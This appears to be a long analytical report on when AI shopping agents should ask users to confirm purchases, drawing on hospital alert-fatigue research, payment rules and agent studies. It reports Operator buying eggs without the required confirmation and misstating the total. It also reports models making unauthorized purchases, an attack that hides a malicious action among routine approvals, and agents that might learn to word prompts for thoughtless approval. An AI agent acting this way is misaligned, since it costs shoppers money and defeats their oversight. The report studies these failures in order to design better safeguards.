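People approved 55% of the unsafe requests when they saw the shortest prompt. Fatigue can hardly explain this, since they made only 12 decisions and half of the requests were unsafe. They probably lacked the information to recognise which requests were unsafe. Adding that information reduced unsafe approvals by 22.5 percentage points, which was most of the improvement.

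The prompt that organised the information around the consequence may have helped further, but this is less certain. After adjustment, it reduced unsafe approvals by another 7.9 points compared with the log, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. For violations that depended on a connection across several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each prompt.

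An incorrect consequence statement can also mislead people. The volunteers saw correct statements, but a working product would need software to generate them. In a separate test of 120 violations, Hossain and colleagues' monitoring software missed seven and was inconclusive on six. They recommend linking each statement to the evidence behind it and studying whether people notice when a statement is wrong.

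A purchase approval prompt could likewise show the shopper's original request next to the cart. For the $149 running shoes that take three weeks to arrive, it might read, "You asked for shoes before your race on Saturday. These will arrive 16 days after it." The shopper would not have to remember the request or work out the delivery date.

Hossain and colleagues point out that habituation may matter more when violations are rare, as mistaken purchases probably would be, and suggest that future studies vary how often violations occur. The more informative prompts took about twice as long to answer as the shortest one. A shopper might spend half a minute checking a laptop order, but probably not every item in a weekly grocery shop.

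## Where prescribing and purchasing differ

A doctor who sees a medication alert chose the drug and usually has a reason for it, whereas the item in a purchase approval prompt was chosen by an agent, perhaps from a shop the shopper has never heard of. This makes an unread prompt more worrying than an unread alert. Many overrides are sound because the doctor weighed the risk before the alert appeared, as the Sanford Health clinicians probably did when a patient had recently taken a similar painkiller. A shopper who taps "Buy" without reading may never have considered the item, unless they have bought it before.

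### What the shopper knows

*I'm a payments expert*, a TechRadar opinion article by a payments consultant, predicts that people will first use agents to buy fairly expensive products that non-experts find hard to judge, such as good Bluetooth headphones. Early sales fit this prediction. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), based on orders the company screens for fraud, reports that agent orders averaged $218 over the Black Friday season, compared with $98 for direct purchases. Price is only a rough guide to how hard a product is to judge, but people may be giving agents the choices they are least able to check themselves.

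A lack of expertise can also have opposite effects in the two settings. In Ancker's study, nurse practitioners accepted drug alerts more often than physicians did, possibly because they had less training in pharmacology. Clinicians who defer to the software reconsider a risky order, whereas shoppers who defer to it buy what the agent picked. The least confident users may therefore benefit most from hospital alerts and least from purchase prompts.

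Shoppers do know what they asked for. Someone who can't compare two noise-cancelling systems can still see that the headphones in the cart are in-ear when they wanted over-ear. This strengthens the case for showing the original request next to the cart, because shoppers can judge whether the two match.

### Who decides when to ask

Hospital software applies its alert rules as written, even if they are badly written. A shopping agent can sometimes skip a confirmation prompt as unnecessary, because the language model that selects the product may also determine whether the user is asked to confirm.

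This went wrong in February 2025 with Operator, an early OpenAI agent that used websites through its own browser. In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), journalist Geoffrey Fowler describes asking Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. Fowler logged it in to grocery delivery services, which also gave it access to the credit cards saved there. Operator found eggs for $5.99 at a service with a $20 minimum order, then switched to Instacart. Fowler walked away from the computer and, a few minutes later, got an alert from a credit card app about a purchase.

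Operator bought a dozen eggs for $13.19 without asking for permission. A tip and fees brought the total to $31.43, but Operator reported it as $19.68. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, dates the purchase to 7 February.

OpenAI's rules required Operator to get confirmation before any purchase. OpenAI told The Washington Post that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. The company said it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations" and was working on stricter requirements and better detection of ambiguous requests.

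Two weeks before the egg purchase, OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reported that Operator asked for confirmation in an average of 92% of the cases that needed it, across 607 test tasks. In a separate test without safeguards, the agent made 13 troublesome mistakes in 100 typical tasks. If missed confirmations and mistakes were independent, about one task in 100 would have both. But they may well tend to occur together, because an agent that misreads "find eggs" as "buy eggs" gets the task wrong and may also treat the request as permission.

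OpenAI estimates that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. That is close to the 92% rate at which the agent asked for confirmation, so OpenAI may have counted a mistake as prevented whenever the agent asked. If people blocked only about 60% of mistakes, as Yan's most protected group did with overreach, confirmations would prevent about 55% (0.92 × 0.60).

Agents have since become more reliable about asking. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that an agent released that July asked in 91% of relevant cases overall and in 100% of financial transactions. OpenAI considers the 91% figure an underestimate. The card doesn't give the number of transactions tested, so the 100% figure doesn't rule out occasional failures.

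Even if Operator had asked Fowler to approve the eggs, its prompt might have shown the wrong total, $19.68. AP2 avoids this problem because the shop signs the total and separate software displays it. But according to Forter, agents placed 80% of their orders in the week of 23 November by filling in forms on stores' ordinary web pages, up from 15% in early September. A payment protocol can't require a prompt on those pages, although the agent's developer can add a fixed check that pauses the agent before it pays.

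Fewer alerts in a hospital is an improvement if the missing ones were irrelevant. When an AI agent sends fewer approval prompts, it may have become more selective, or it may have stopped requesting approval when it should.

### What a mistake costs

An adverse drug event can cause permanent injury, while a mistaken purchase often ends in a refund. OpenAI judged that users could easily reverse eight of Operator's 13 mistakes within a few minutes. The other five included a wrong item in a food delivery order, which would be hard to return.

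The price of a purchase is therefore a poor measure of the possible loss:

Loss = price − refund + cost of putting the mistake right

Suppose an agent buys the wrong coat for $249, and the shopper returns it for a full refund, losing only $15 in postage and some time. If the agent books a non-refundable trip for the wrong weekend at $509, the shopper loses the full price. The trip costs about twice as much as the coat, but the mistake loses the shopper about 34 times as much money. The two prices are Forter's averages for agent orders of physical goods and travel, and travel is the most expensive category in its data.

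The price of a subscription can rise after an introductory period. Fowler also asked Operator to find a cheaper internet plan than the current one, which cost $68 a month. Operator misread a $13 saving as a price of $13 a month. When Fowler asked for the full price, it corrected the error and found that the plan would cost about $55 a month at first and $71 after the introductory period. A prompt that showed only the first payment would have made the plan look cheaper than the current one.

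This wide range of losses strengthens the clinical case for tiering, if companies sort purchases by the money a shopper could not recover. The clinical case against hard stops is weaker for purchases. The Philadelphia trial ended early because patients waited for treatment, but waiting another day for a coat does little harm. Hard stops still call for caution when a purchase is urgent, such as the last seat on a flight to a funeral.

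### How many prompts people see

The Riyadh hospitals showed 87 alerts for every 100 drug orders. Agent purchases are still rare. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) cites a New York Times report that agents placed $20 million in orders through the payment company Stripe between Black Friday and Cyber Monday in 2026. At the $218 average in Forter's data, that would be only about 92,000 orders. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for a shopping task but only 23% trust it to handle transactions. These figures don't show how often each user buys through an agent.

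Someone whose agent makes three purchases a week would see about 39 approval prompts in 90 days. In the UCLA study, physicians became less responsive only after they had seen more than 333 alerts in 90 days, or nearly four a day. Shoppers may have a different threshold, but the low volume weakens the prediction that repetition alone will stop them from reading the prompts.

Seeing few prompts doesn't guarantee that shoppers will read them. Even the UCLA physicians who had seen the fewest alerts responded to only 39% of the depression notices. If 3% of carts contain a mistake, a shopper who makes three purchases a week would see one only about every 11 weeks, so nearly every prompt would seem unnecessary. The same agent may also ask about emails, calendar entries and passwords, and people could get used to approving all of its requests. Fowler considered Operator's constant pauses for information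 one of its biggest limitations.

The volume of agent purchases may also grow quickly. Forter's network had 16 times as many agent orders at the end of November as in the first week of September. In *Visa thinks it's a great idea for AI agents to shop*, Ortutay and Sweet (2026) report that Visa's product chief, Jack Forestell, expects people to approve most agent purchases at first. Forestell then imagined a shopper who had approved a thousand purchases and whose agent offered to stop asking for approval.

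A shopper would take more than six years to give a thousand approvals at three purchases a week, or less than seven months at five a day. Either way, the approvals would be weak evidence that the shopper trusts the agent.

### What can still catch a mistake

Pharmacists and nurses can question an order after a doctor overrides an alert, and they have the training and the patient's record to do it well. The checks that follow a purchase are less suited to finding a wrong item:

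| Later safeguard | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Card issuer's fraud check | A payment unlike the customer's usual spending | The wrong shoe size from an ordinary shop |
| Payment notification | A purchase the shopper did not expect | A mistake in a purchase they did expect |
| Return to the shop | A wrong item that the shopper notices in time | Travel or food that the seller won't refund |
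| Payment dispute | A charge the shopper did not authorize | An agent's mistake in a purchase that counts as authorized |

The notification alerted Fowler to the purchase, but only after Operator had paid. For returnable goods such as shoes, opening the parcel may be a better check than any prompt, because the shopper can try them on.

Issuer checks also produce false alarms. Doctors see the alerts that interrupt them, but according to PYMNTS's *Agentic Commerce May Force New Focus on False Declines*, a shopper may never learn that a bank rejected a legitimate purchase, because the agent may give up or switch to another merchant.

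How disputes will be handled is less certain. Forestell told Ortutay and Sweet that Visa would ask, as usual, whether the customer intended the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly. Forestell acknowledged that this approach might have to change if both did their part but something went wrong in between, which is where an agent's mistake would fall.

The evidence is also harder to assemble for purchases. A hospital keeps it in one system, but in Luitel's shirt example, the retailer, the payment service and the agent's provider each hold only part of it. Reviewing agent purchases as thoroughly as Slight and colleagues reviewed overrides could require records from all three.

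Several banks have told customers they are responsible for their agents' mistakes, according to Collins (2026) in *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*. Citibank's *Agreement for Online Funds Transfers*, updated in November 2026, treats an agent's instructions as authorized even if they exceed or conflict with what the customer asked for. This matters because a US rule called Regulation E limits customers' losses only from unauthorized electronic transfers, as the banking software company Backbase explains. Citibank's agreement covers bank transfers, not card purchases. Bank of America wants a human to approve money leaving an account, according to Albu (2026) in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*.

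A card company may take on more of the risk. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* describes planned protection for charges caused by a registered agent's mistake. The customer would first have to try to return the item, and the company might reject claims based on subjective requests, such as a request for the "best" product. The protection could presumably cover shoes in the wrong size but not shoes that are less comfortable than the shopper hoped.

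Missing a prompt is less serious when the purchase is easy to refund, because later checks can still catch the mistake, as they can after a missed alert in a hospital. Later checks help far less with a non-refundable trip, where the prompt may be the last chance to catch a wrong date in time.

### Who gains from a quick approval

A hospital earns nothing when a doctor ignores an alert. Fear of lawsuits gives software vendors a reason to warn too often, while a company that takes a fee on each completed purchase has a reason to ask for approval less often. OpenAI charged merchants 4% for sales through Instant Checkout, a ChatGPT feature that it retired in March 2026, according to Ortutay and Sweet. At that rate, a $218 order earns $8.72, and an order that the shopper rejects earns nothing. Landymore reports that Meta is counting on transaction fees to offset the cost of its free agent, Muse.

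These fees give companies a motive to weaken their prompts to increase sales, but they are not evidence that any company has done so. Companies also have reasons to prevent mistakes, since returns and complaints cost money and most people don't yet trust AI to buy for them. Even so, the incentive makes it riskier to apply the clinical argument for fewer alerts to purchase prompts. A hospital that removes an alert may take on legal risk to save clinicians' attention, whereas a company that removes a prompt may earn more even if its customers are worse off. The company should have to show that returns and unwanted purchases did not rise afterwards.

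Fraudsters can also influence what an agent proposes to buy, whereas a drug interaction isn't an attempt to deceive anyone. *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams* (Revell, 2026) reports that banks are concerned about fraud through these agents.

### Whether the comparison can guide design

A critic could argue that these differences are too great for hospitals to be a useful guide. Shoppers judge an agent's choice instead of their own, see few prompts and can often get their money back. They may not have alert fatigue, in which case cutting prompts as hospitals do could be harmful. People who see three prompts a week might be barely more attentive if they saw fewer, and they might lose a chance to catch the agent's mistakes.

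The evidence from the Dutch trial and from Brigham and Women's also leaves unclear how well the remedy works even in hospitals. The critic would conclude that companies should test their prompts on shoppers instead of relying on evidence from hospitals.

But the most useful clinical lessons, about false alarms and misleading approval rates, apply even if shoppers are unlike doctors. A company that ignored these lessons could test its prompts on thousands of shoppers and still measure the wrong thing.

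Hospitals also have years of records of medication alerts, while in December 2026 Stripe's head of economic research described agent shopping as "a three-month-old technology". Nobody yet knows how people will respond to purchase prompts in their second year of using an agent.

The critic is probably right that hospitals' experience can't determine how many prompts a company should show, but it is a better guide to measuring whether the prompts work. A company could test how much further the comparison holds by planting mistakes in some approval prompts. If shoppers who see three prompts a week catch as many planted mistakes after a year as in their first week, alert fatigue is a poor model for their behaviour. If they catch far fewer, the low volume has not protected them, and the hospitals' experience is more relevant than the critic allows.

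## Deciding which agent purchases need an interrupting confirmation

A purchase approval prompt is worth showing if it helps the shopper more than it burdens them. A company can apply this test before anyone knows whether shoppers get alert fatigue, because fatigue is only one of the burdens.

Suppose an agent is about to make a purchase that has a chance p of being wrong. If it is wrong, the shopper loses L, the amount they can't get back through a refund, a return or a dispute. Buying without asking therefore costs the shopper p × L on average.

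If the agent asks first, the shopper catches a mistake with probability d. The mistakes they miss still cost p × L × (1 − d) on average, and the prompt adds two costs of its own. The first, c, is the time and trouble of answering. The second, k, is the harm the prompt does by making the shopper less attentive to other prompts. Asking is better when:

p × L > p × L × (1 − d) + c + k

This simplifies to:

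p × L × d > c + k

Because the left side is a product, a prompt is useless if any of the three numbers is close to zero. An expensive coat with free returns has a small L. A laptop with the wrong type of memory may have a small d, because many shoppers wouldn't recognise the mistake even if they read carefully.

Besides a few seconds of reading, c includes the chance that a ticket sells out while the agent waits, or that the shopper turns down something they wanted. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people refused roughly one in ten legitimate requests.

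The timing of a confirmation request also matters. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), Oh, Do and colleagues presented 30 people with scenarios in which an agent offered unrequested help. Participants often rejected help that competed with what they were doing, and preferred to postpone it when there was no deadline. An agent reordering detergent could probably wait until the evening to ask for confirmation.

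The cost k is the hardest to measure, and it may include more than ordinary tiredness, because a dishonest seller might try to bury a bad charge among many small requests. In Turan's simulation of a reviewer who tires, an attacker hid one malicious action among many harmless ones. When the system asked the reviewer to approve 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When it asked for approval of only 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless actions. These figures, like the simulation's other results, depend on how quickly the reviewer is assumed to tire.

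### Forty purchases, with assumed numbers

Consider a shopper whose agent makes 40 purchases, about three months' worth at three a week. All the inputs here are assumed:

| | Routine | Consequential |
|---|---|---|
| Number of purchases | 36 | 4 |
| Chance that each is wrong (p) | 1% | 3% |
| Loss the shopper can't recover (L) | $5 | $400 |
| Total expected loss without prompts | $1.80 | $48.00 |

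The savings depend on which purchases the agent asks about and how often the shopper catches a mistake:

| Policy | Chance of catching a mistake (d) | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about all 40 | 10% | $4.98 |
| Ask about the 4 consequential purchases | 40% | $19.20 |
| Ask about the 4 consequential purchases | 10% | $4.80 |

The values of d are also assumed, though both fall within the range measured in Anthropic's and Yan's tests. Asking about four purchases saves nearly four times as much as asking about all 40 if fewer prompts make the shopper more attentive, and only $0.18 less if they don't.

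The shopper would have to answer 36 more prompts to save that $0.18. If each takes eight seconds and the shopper's time is worth $15 an hour, each prompt costs about 3 cents and saves half a cent. Asking selectively would therefore make sense even if prompts caused no fatigue. But a prompt for a consequential purchase saves $1.20 at the lower detection rate and costs only about 13 cents, even if the shopper spends 30 seconds on it.

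But fatigue would make the routine prompts much more harmful. Suppose they cause detection to fall from 40% to 10%. The shopper then loses $14.40 of protection on the four consequential purchases, which makes k about 40 cents per routine prompt, more than ten times the cost of the shopper's time.

This result depends on routine purchases being cheap and rarely wrong, which is why they account for less than 4% of the expected loss in the example. If 5% of them were wrong and each mistake cost $20, each routine prompt would save 10 cents at a detection rate of 10%, which is more than the 3 cents of time it takes. Asking about all 40 purchases would save $8.40, compared with $4.80 for asking about four. Asking about only four would be better only if it made the shopper more attentive, so the company would need to know how much fatigue reduces detection.

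The example's mix of purchases may also differ from what people buy through agents today. *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026) reports Meta's statement that purchases through its Muse agent average more than $200, which is close to Forter's figure of $218. If people mostly use agents for purchases of that size and buy items like detergent themselves, a selective policy would remove fewer prompts than in the example.

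If the software misclassifies one of the four consequential purchases as routine, the shopper loses $4.80 of expected protection at the 40% detection rate. That is about 27 times what they lose by giving up all 36 routine prompts at the 10% rate. When it's unclear which kind a purchase is, the software should ask the shopper to confirm it.

A language model may not be able to do this sorting alone. Turan tested one on 125 coding actions, many deliberately hard to judge, and it could catch every dangerous action only by also flagging almost all the safe ones. Purchases should be easier to sort, because a shop usually states the price and refund terms.

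### When people would let an agent buy on its own

In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) asked people when an agent should get confirmation before buying. They wrote 270 cases about clothing and hotel bookings, based on concerns in real customer reviews. For example, a shopper who has complained about narrow shoes might ask an agent to buy a pair. Fifteen annotators took the shopper's role and chose the most they would allow the agent to do: "don't buy", "confirm first" or "buy automatically".

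Each set of cases began with a purchase that had everything in its favour. The item suited the shopper's taste, the product information answered their main concern, the price was normal, they could return it, and there was no rush. The researchers then usually changed one factor at a time. The four main factors fit the decision rule fairly well:

- **Evidence:** p is higher if the product page says nothing about the shopper's main concern, such as whether the shoes are wide enough.
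- **Reversibility:** L is higher if the shopper can't return the item.
- **Price:** L is also higher for an expensive item, unless the shopper can get a refund.
- **Urgency:** c is higher if the item may sell out while the agent waits for an answer.

Even in the most favourable case, 37 of 63 answers withheld permission to buy automatically (33 were "confirm first" and four were "don't buy"). Across all the cases, people allowed an automatic purchase in 50% of answers about hotel bookings and 25% of answers about clothing.

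Shimizu and colleagues gave the same kinds of cases to 16 language models. With instructions that encouraged them to buy without checking back, the models went much further than people would have allowed:

| Case | People's answers allowing automatic purchase | Share of cases in which models went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Everything favourable | 41% | 97% |
| Item a poor match for the shopper's taste | 29% | 89% |
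| No returns or refunds | Few, since nearly everyone chose "confirm first" | 83% for clothing, 90% for hotels |

The most worrying result is that the models mostly disregarded whether a purchase was refundable once the instructions were permissive. Reversibility was the factor people agreed on most, and it largely determines L.

Price also had little effect on whether the models went ahead, as long as it was below the shopper's stated limit. With permissive instructions, they went ahead in 91% to 99% of cases, whether the item cost 12% or 90% of the limit. When the item cost 20% more than the limit, they went ahead in only 0.4% of cases. A spending limit therefore seems to work well for stopping purchases above it, but with a $150 limit, the models were no less likely to go ahead with a $135 purchase than with an $18 one. A company that wants extra care with purchases below the limit has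 to build it in separately.

The models stopped more often when evidence was missing, but under the most permissive instruction they still went ahead in about 40% of cases where the product information was absent or contradictory. In 60% of the purchases with weak evidence, the same model had reported that the evidence was missing or conflicting, so better product knowledge would not have prevented those purchases.

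#### A separate check on the evidence

Shimizu and colleagues then tested a second, cheaper model as a check. It read only the shopper's main concern and the product information. If the information didn't resolve the concern, the check replaced the purchase with a request for confirmation.

This check produced 181 confirmations across the 16 models under the most permissive instruction, compared with 657 for always asking. It stopped every purchase with weak evidence and asked needlessly in 2% of the purchases with good evidence.

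Real shops would probably be harder for the check, because the researchers wrote the gaps in the evidence themselves and made them fairly clear. The check also assessed only evidence, so it would let through a well-documented purchase that the shopper couldn't return. Nobody answered the 181 confirmations, so the study shows that a check can reduce the number of prompts, but it doesn't measure how many mistakes people would catch.

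The check also triggered confirmations less often than people said they wanted. In the most favourable case, it added none, even though more than half of the answers were "confirm first".

#### How far people disagreed

Agreement between annotators was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Pairs of annotators gave the same answer 71% of the time for non-refundable purchases, but only 35% of the time for a suspicious bargain from an unrated seller.

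Some of this disagreement seems to be personal. A simple model trained on 30 to 40 of a person's own answers typically predicted 79% of their other decisions about whether to allow an automatic purchase. That is a useful but modest improvement over always guessing the person's more common answer, which was right 68% of the time in a related comparison. The predictions didn't carry over between types of purchase for the one annotator who judged all 270 cases. A model trained on that person's clothing decisions and tested on hotels, or the reverse, was right about 31% of the time, which is no better than guessing among three options.

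The researchers also turned each person's answers into written rules and gave them to the models. The share of relevant cases in which a model made an unauthorized purchase fell from 39–87%, depending on the model, to 11–48%. This is a large improvement, but the remaining rate is still far too high for written rules to be the only safeguard.

These findings come from role-play in which annotators judged invented offers for a shopper described to them and spent no money. The annotators came from the researchers' own professional network, and two of them, who supplied 30% of the answers, are authors of the study. Leaving those two out changes little, since 25 of the remaining 45 answers still withheld automatic purchase in the most favourable case. No annotator judged the same case twice, so some of the apparent differences between annotators could be inconsistency in each person's own judgments.

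#### Reconciling the rule with what people want

Under the decision rule, an agent should make many routine purchases without asking. But most of Shimizu's annotators wanted to confirm even a favourable purchase, and Yan's participants also preferred to be asked.

A company shouldn't dismiss this preference just because people rarely catch mistakes. In Oh and colleagues' study, participants' trust fell sharply after an agent once went further than they wanted, even though the result was correct. Trust did not necessarily recover when the agent went back to respecting their wishes. A silent purchase can therefore reduce trust, a harm that p × L does not include.

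The agent could ask once for a standing authorization, such as "May I reorder this detergent from this shop whenever it costs less than $20?" This is better than asking about every refill because the shopper still makes the decision, but only once, when there is something to think about. Yan recommends that permission settings make clear which decisions a rule settles in advance and which it leaves for later. A setting with only the rule "ask me about spending" leaves almost every decision for later.

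### What European payment rules exempt

Payment regulators have already had to decide when to interrupt a buyer. European law generally requires strong customer authentication for online payments, which means that buyers must prove their identity in two ways, such as with a phone and a fingerprint. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets banks and other payment providers skip this step in several situations:

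| Exemption | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| Low value | The payment is no more than €30. Since the last authentication, earlier payments total no more than €100 or number no more than five |
| Low risk | The provider's fraud rate is low enough, the amount is below a set ceiling, and a real-time check finds nothing suspicious |
| Trusted payee | The customer has already put the payee on a trusted list, using authentication |
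| Recurring payment | The amount and payee stay the same, and the customer authenticated the first payment |

The UK's version of the low-value rule has a limit of £25 per payment, according to the FCA's *Article 16 Low-value transactions* (2021).

A shopping company could copy the running total in the low-value exemption. With a price limit alone, an agent could spend $25 a day for months without triggering a prompt. If the company also limits total spending since the last confirmation, repeated small mistakes eventually come to the shopper's attention.

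The low-risk exemption resembles the decision rule more closely. The provider has to check for warning signs such as unusual spending, an unfamiliar device, malware and a payee in a high-risk location. It then combines several factors into a risk score for each payment. Similar signals could help a company estimate p, although they are better at detecting fraud than ordering errors such as a wrong shoe size.

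The thresholds themselves are a poor guide to when an agent should ask for confirmation. Authentication checks who is paying, while a purchase approval prompt should also check what they are buying. The low-value limit is based on price, so a nonrefundable €25 ticket may fall under it while a €200 coat with free returns does not, even though the ticket could have the larger L in the decision rule.

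These exemptions remain in force, but the EU is replacing its payment law. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council of the EU adopted its position on the new Payment Services Regulation on 29 October. As of 2 November, the regulation was not yet law because Parliament still had to vote. According to *The new EU payments rulebook*, a summary of the draft by the law firm HSF Kramer, the regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force. It therefore could not apply before late August 2028.

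The new regulation, which is not yet law, may make silent purchases harder in Europe. Sellers can charge a customer without fresh authentication for some payments that the seller initiates. *An agent's purchase is not an MIT* (Berryman, 2026) argues that an agent's purchase would not qualify, because a customer who tells an agent "buy me this" has initiated the payment. A standing authorization could still qualify if the customer gave it directly to the seller. This is one payment specialist's reading, and regulators may interpret the text differently.

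If that reading is right, a company could decide that a purchase doesn't need a prompt and still have to authenticate the shopper. Above the low-value limit, it would need either another exemption or the shopper's fingerprint. If it has to interrupt the shopper anyway, it should show the item, seller and return terms on the authentication screen.

Some companies limit the possible loss instead. Freshfields (2026), a law firm, describes "AI wallets" that the customer fills in advance and the agent can spend from without asking. A $100 wallet limits the customer's total loss to $100. This suits household refills but is little help with a $500 flight.

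### Five purchases and how the agent should handle them

As with the office chair, the form of interruption should fit the kind of mistake. The chances and losses in these examples are assumed:

| Purchase | Expected loss without a prompt | What the agent should do | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refill of the usual detergent, from the usual shop at the usual price | 1% × $5 = $0.05 | Buy silently and send a receipt | Even a shopper who caught every mistake would save only 5 cents per prompt |
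| $60 headphones from an unfamiliar seller with no ratings | 5% × $60 = $3 | Ask for confirmation, with the seller and return terms shown first | The item may never arrive, and people disagree about whether to trust such sellers |
| $500 non-refundable flight | 3% × $500 = $15 | Ask for re-authentication, with the dates and route next to the original request | A wrong date or an impostor would cost the full fare |
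| New subscription at $10 a month, rising to $20 | 5% × $80 = $4 | Ask for confirmation, with the later price and first-year total shown | One approval leads to many payments, and the first is the smallest |
| $180 coat when the shopper's limit is $150 | Not needed | Refuse to buy, and tell the shopper why | The shopper has already ruled it out |

At a detection rate of 20%, a prompt for the headphones would save 60 cents and one for the flight $3. Both are well above the cost of half a minute. A prompt for the detergent would save 1 cent.

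The agent should refuse to buy a coat that is over the limit, even by only $30, rather than ask the shopper to approve it. Yan's participants often approved actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take, so a prompt at the moment of purchase could defeat the purpose of the limit. The shopper can still raise the limit in the settings, away from the appeal of a particular coat. If the purchase is urgent, the agent should explain the refusal immediately so the shopper has time to act.

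A subscription needs a prompt when it begins and another if its terms change from what the shopper agreed to. European law is a useful model because it exempts recurring payments from repeated authentication only when the amount and payee stay the same. If the shopper agreed to a price rise from $10 to $20, a notice before the change may be enough. If the price rises to $25 instead, the agent should ask again or cancel. Where the law requires authentication for a new subscription, the agent should combine it with the confirmation.

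Many purchases fit more than one row. Detergent from an unfamiliar seller is no longer a routine refill, and a hotel room that the shopper can't cancel is closer to the flight, even if it is cheap. The agent should follow the strictest row that applies. Urgency should never move a purchase to a less strict row. In Shimizu's study, a low-stock warning made models given the most permissive instruction 12 percentage points more likely to buy an item with weak evidence. A false "only two left" message might have the same effect in a real shop.

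The company should put these decisions in fixed code wherever it can, so that the agent can't skip a prompt as Operator did with the eggs. Code can reliably check the price, the seller's name, the shopper's limits and whether the shop has marked an item as final sale. A separate model could judge what code can't, such as whether a product page answers the shopper's concern.

An approval should also expire if the purchase changes. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, one of the four systems that Jiang and colleagues analysed, limits payment tokens by amount, currency, merchant, checkout session and expiry time. Such a token can stop a $60 approval from being used for an $80 order. It may not stop a seller from changing the return policy, so the agent should check again that the terms match the approved ones just before it pays.

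### Testing the policy with planted mistakes

A company can't rely on an assumed value of d for long, but it can measure d with a seeded test. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes a missed error in such a test as direct evidence of degraded judgement.

The planted mistakes should resemble real ones, so the company could take them from past returns and complaints. It might move a flight's date by a week or replace over-ear headphones with in-ear ones.

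Customers should agree in advance that they may receive unannounced test prompts. When the company cancels an order with a planted mistake, it should explain what happened and offer the correct purchase straight away, so that nobody misses a fare because of a test.

Planted mistakes must also be rare. If customers expect them, they will look harder and the test will overstate d. Suppose 10,000 customers each see four prompts in a quarter, and the company plants a mistake in 1% of the prompts. It would get 400 results, and the average customer would see a planted mistake about once every six years. If customers caught 160 of the 400, the estimate of d would be 40%, give or take about five percentage points.

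If the company ran 200 tests on new customers and 200 on customers who have used the agent for a year, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to about 27%. Detecting a smaller fall would require more tests or a longer wait. The company should count only each person's first test, because someone who has just missed a planted mistake may read the next few prompts unusually carefully.

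Seeded tests measure only whether people notice mistakes that appear in the prompt, so they miss errors that the prompt doesn't show. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests comparing the agent's summary of its actions with the raw log. For purchases, the company could compare the total in each prompt with the amount the shop charged, which would have exposed Operator's wrong total for the eggs.

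The same paper recommends tracking whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as users tire. An agent that learns from approvals could, in principle, learn to write prompts that people approve without thinking. Fixed wording for the price, seller, dates and return terms would make this harder.

#### Checking the purchases nobody approved

Purchases the agent makes without asking the customer need their own check, just as a hospital has to keep logging the alerts it hides. A few days after delivery, the company could ask a random sample of customers whether the agent bought the right thing. It should also look at returns, but not rely on them alone, since many people won't bother to return a $6 bottle of the wrong detergent.

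Suppose the company checks 1,000 silent purchases and finds 10 mistakes. The estimate of p is 1%, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%. If the average loss is $5 and shoppers catch 10% of mistakes when prompted, a prompt would save less than 1 cent even at 1.8%, so silent purchase would still be the right choice. If the average loss were $40, the prompt could save 7 cents, which is more than the value of the time it takes. The company should then look for the expensive mistakes and move that kind of purchase to a stricter row.

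The earlier randomized experiment, which varies how many prompts customers see, could help estimate k. If customers who see more prompts catch at least as many planted mistakes as those who see fewer, k is probably small, though a short test could miss a decline that takes a year to appear.

### When to retire a prompt

A prompt is a candidate for retirement when p × L × d stays below c + k, but whether to remove it depends on why the product is low. If p or L has fallen, perhaps because a shop now offers free returns, the prompt has little left to protect and the company can remove it.

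If d is low, the company should try to improve the prompt before removing it. Suppose a test shows that shoppers catch only 1% of mistakes in the four consequential purchases. Each prompt then saves 12 cents but takes about 13 cents of the shopper's time, so on those figures it isn't worth showing. Yet the shopper still faces an expected loss of $48. The company could, for instance, show the original request next to the cart. If that fails, it could replace the prompt with other protection, such as a few hours' delay before payment or a preference for refundable fares.

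A high approval rate isn't a reason to remove a prompt, just as a high override rate didn't justify removing the blood thinner alert at Leuven.

The European fraud rules suggest a timetable for withdrawing and restoring exemptions. A payment provider must stop using the low-risk exemption for a type of payment if its fraud rate is too high for two consecutive quarters. It can resume after one quarter at an acceptable rate, once it has notified the authorities. The European Commission also requires providers to calculate the rate over all remote payments of that type, whether or not the customer authenticated them. Otherwise, a provider could overlook fraud in the payments it had exempted.

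A shopping company should probably be quicker to restore a prompt than to remove one, especially if it earns a fee on each sale. For example, it could require two good quarters before removing a prompt and restore it after one bad quarter. It should set the thresholds before it sees the results. L should be the customer's loss rather than the company's.

After retiring a prompt, the company could keep showing it to a random 5% of customers for a while. If the other 95% start to report unwanted purchases at a higher rate than this group, the prompt was preventing more of them than the seeded tests suggested. If reports rise in both groups, for example after an update to the agent's language model, p has changed, and the company should check its silent purchases again before relying on the old estimate.
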